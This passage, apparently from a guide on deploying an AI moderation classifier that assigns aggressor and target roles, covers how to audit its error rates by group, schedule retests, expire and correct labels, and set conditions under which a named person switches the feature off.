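The model wrongly blamed about 300 of an estimated 8,850 people who weren't aggressors, a false-aggressor rate of 3.4% per person. It also missed an estimated 450 of 1,150 real aggressors, or 39%. The estimate of 450 is rough because it rests on ten cases, and the true number could be from about 250 to 800, so the audit needs a larger sample of people the model didn't label as aggressors. The 3.4% rate also mixes targets with bystanders who were never likely to be blamed, so the audit has to report targets and defenders separately.

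A platform can compare groups without keeping a register of users' identities. Reviewers who know a dialect can record whether an audited message uses it, and the platform can invite people in the sample to describe themselves. If a group has too few cases in a month, the platform can pool several months, or it can sample that group's dialect more heavily and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

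The other checks fit around the audit:

| Check | When | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Monthly | The old and new role for each one, by group, with the number of appeals |
| Planted wrong labels | Every few months | How often reviewers confirm them, compared with reviewers who see no label |
| Reruns of the tests for replies, slurs, dialect and gender | Before any change of model, prompt, threshold or policy | Both error rates for each group, on the same cases as before |
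| Fresh test cases | At least yearly | New slang, new kinds of conflict and errors found on appeal |

A single count of reversals isn't enough, because changing a label from "aggressor" to "target" corrects a different failure than changing it from "aggressor" to "mutual". Vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name, and running a small, fixed set of test conversations every day can show that its answers have shifted. Part of the full test set should stay secret from whoever tunes the model, because otherwise they will gradually fit the model to it.

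Stored labels need an expiry date. A label used only to queue a case for review has no further use once a reviewer closes the case. A label that supports a strike should expire with the strike. Neither should affect which roles people are assigned in a later conflict, since many people who attack others are targets at other times. The platform can keep an audit copy for a limited period, where moderators can't see it.

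When a reviewer overturns a label, the platform has to correct everything based on it. For Carla, that would mean removing the strike, recalculating any penalty it triggered, restoring her message if it broke no rule, and correcting the example if it had entered the training data. The platform should also look for other wrong decisions with the same cause. If it had told a school or a parent about the label, it should tell them about the mistake. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform those it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

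Finally, the platform should decide before launch what would make it switch the feature off, and name a person who can do so without asking the team that built it. Reasonable conditions include:

- the audit shows, beyond sampling error, that the false-aggressor rate for targets or defenders in any group is above the agreed maximum
- the share of missed attacks is above its own maximum
- a new version fails a test that the old one passed, and the old one is no longer available
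- reviewers confirm planted wrong labels much more often than they make the same mistakes unaided
- appeals wait longer than the penalties they contest
- no available reviewer knows a language or dialect in which the feature operates

A small monthly sample will sometimes exceed a limit by chance. If the agreed maximum is 5% and an audit finds 7 errors among 100 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 14%. The platform could then suspend automatic penalties, audit several hundred more cases and decide based on the result. It shouldn't wait for a larger sample after a single wrongful report to a school or a parent, because one such report shows that the safeguards for the most harmful use have failed.

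When the feature is switched off, role labels should stop triggering any action, but users should still be able to report messages, mute each other and get help from moderators. If the last condition applies only to one dialect, the feature can stay on elsewhere, provided that conversations in that dialect are handled through ordinary reporting and its speakers don't wait longer for protection.
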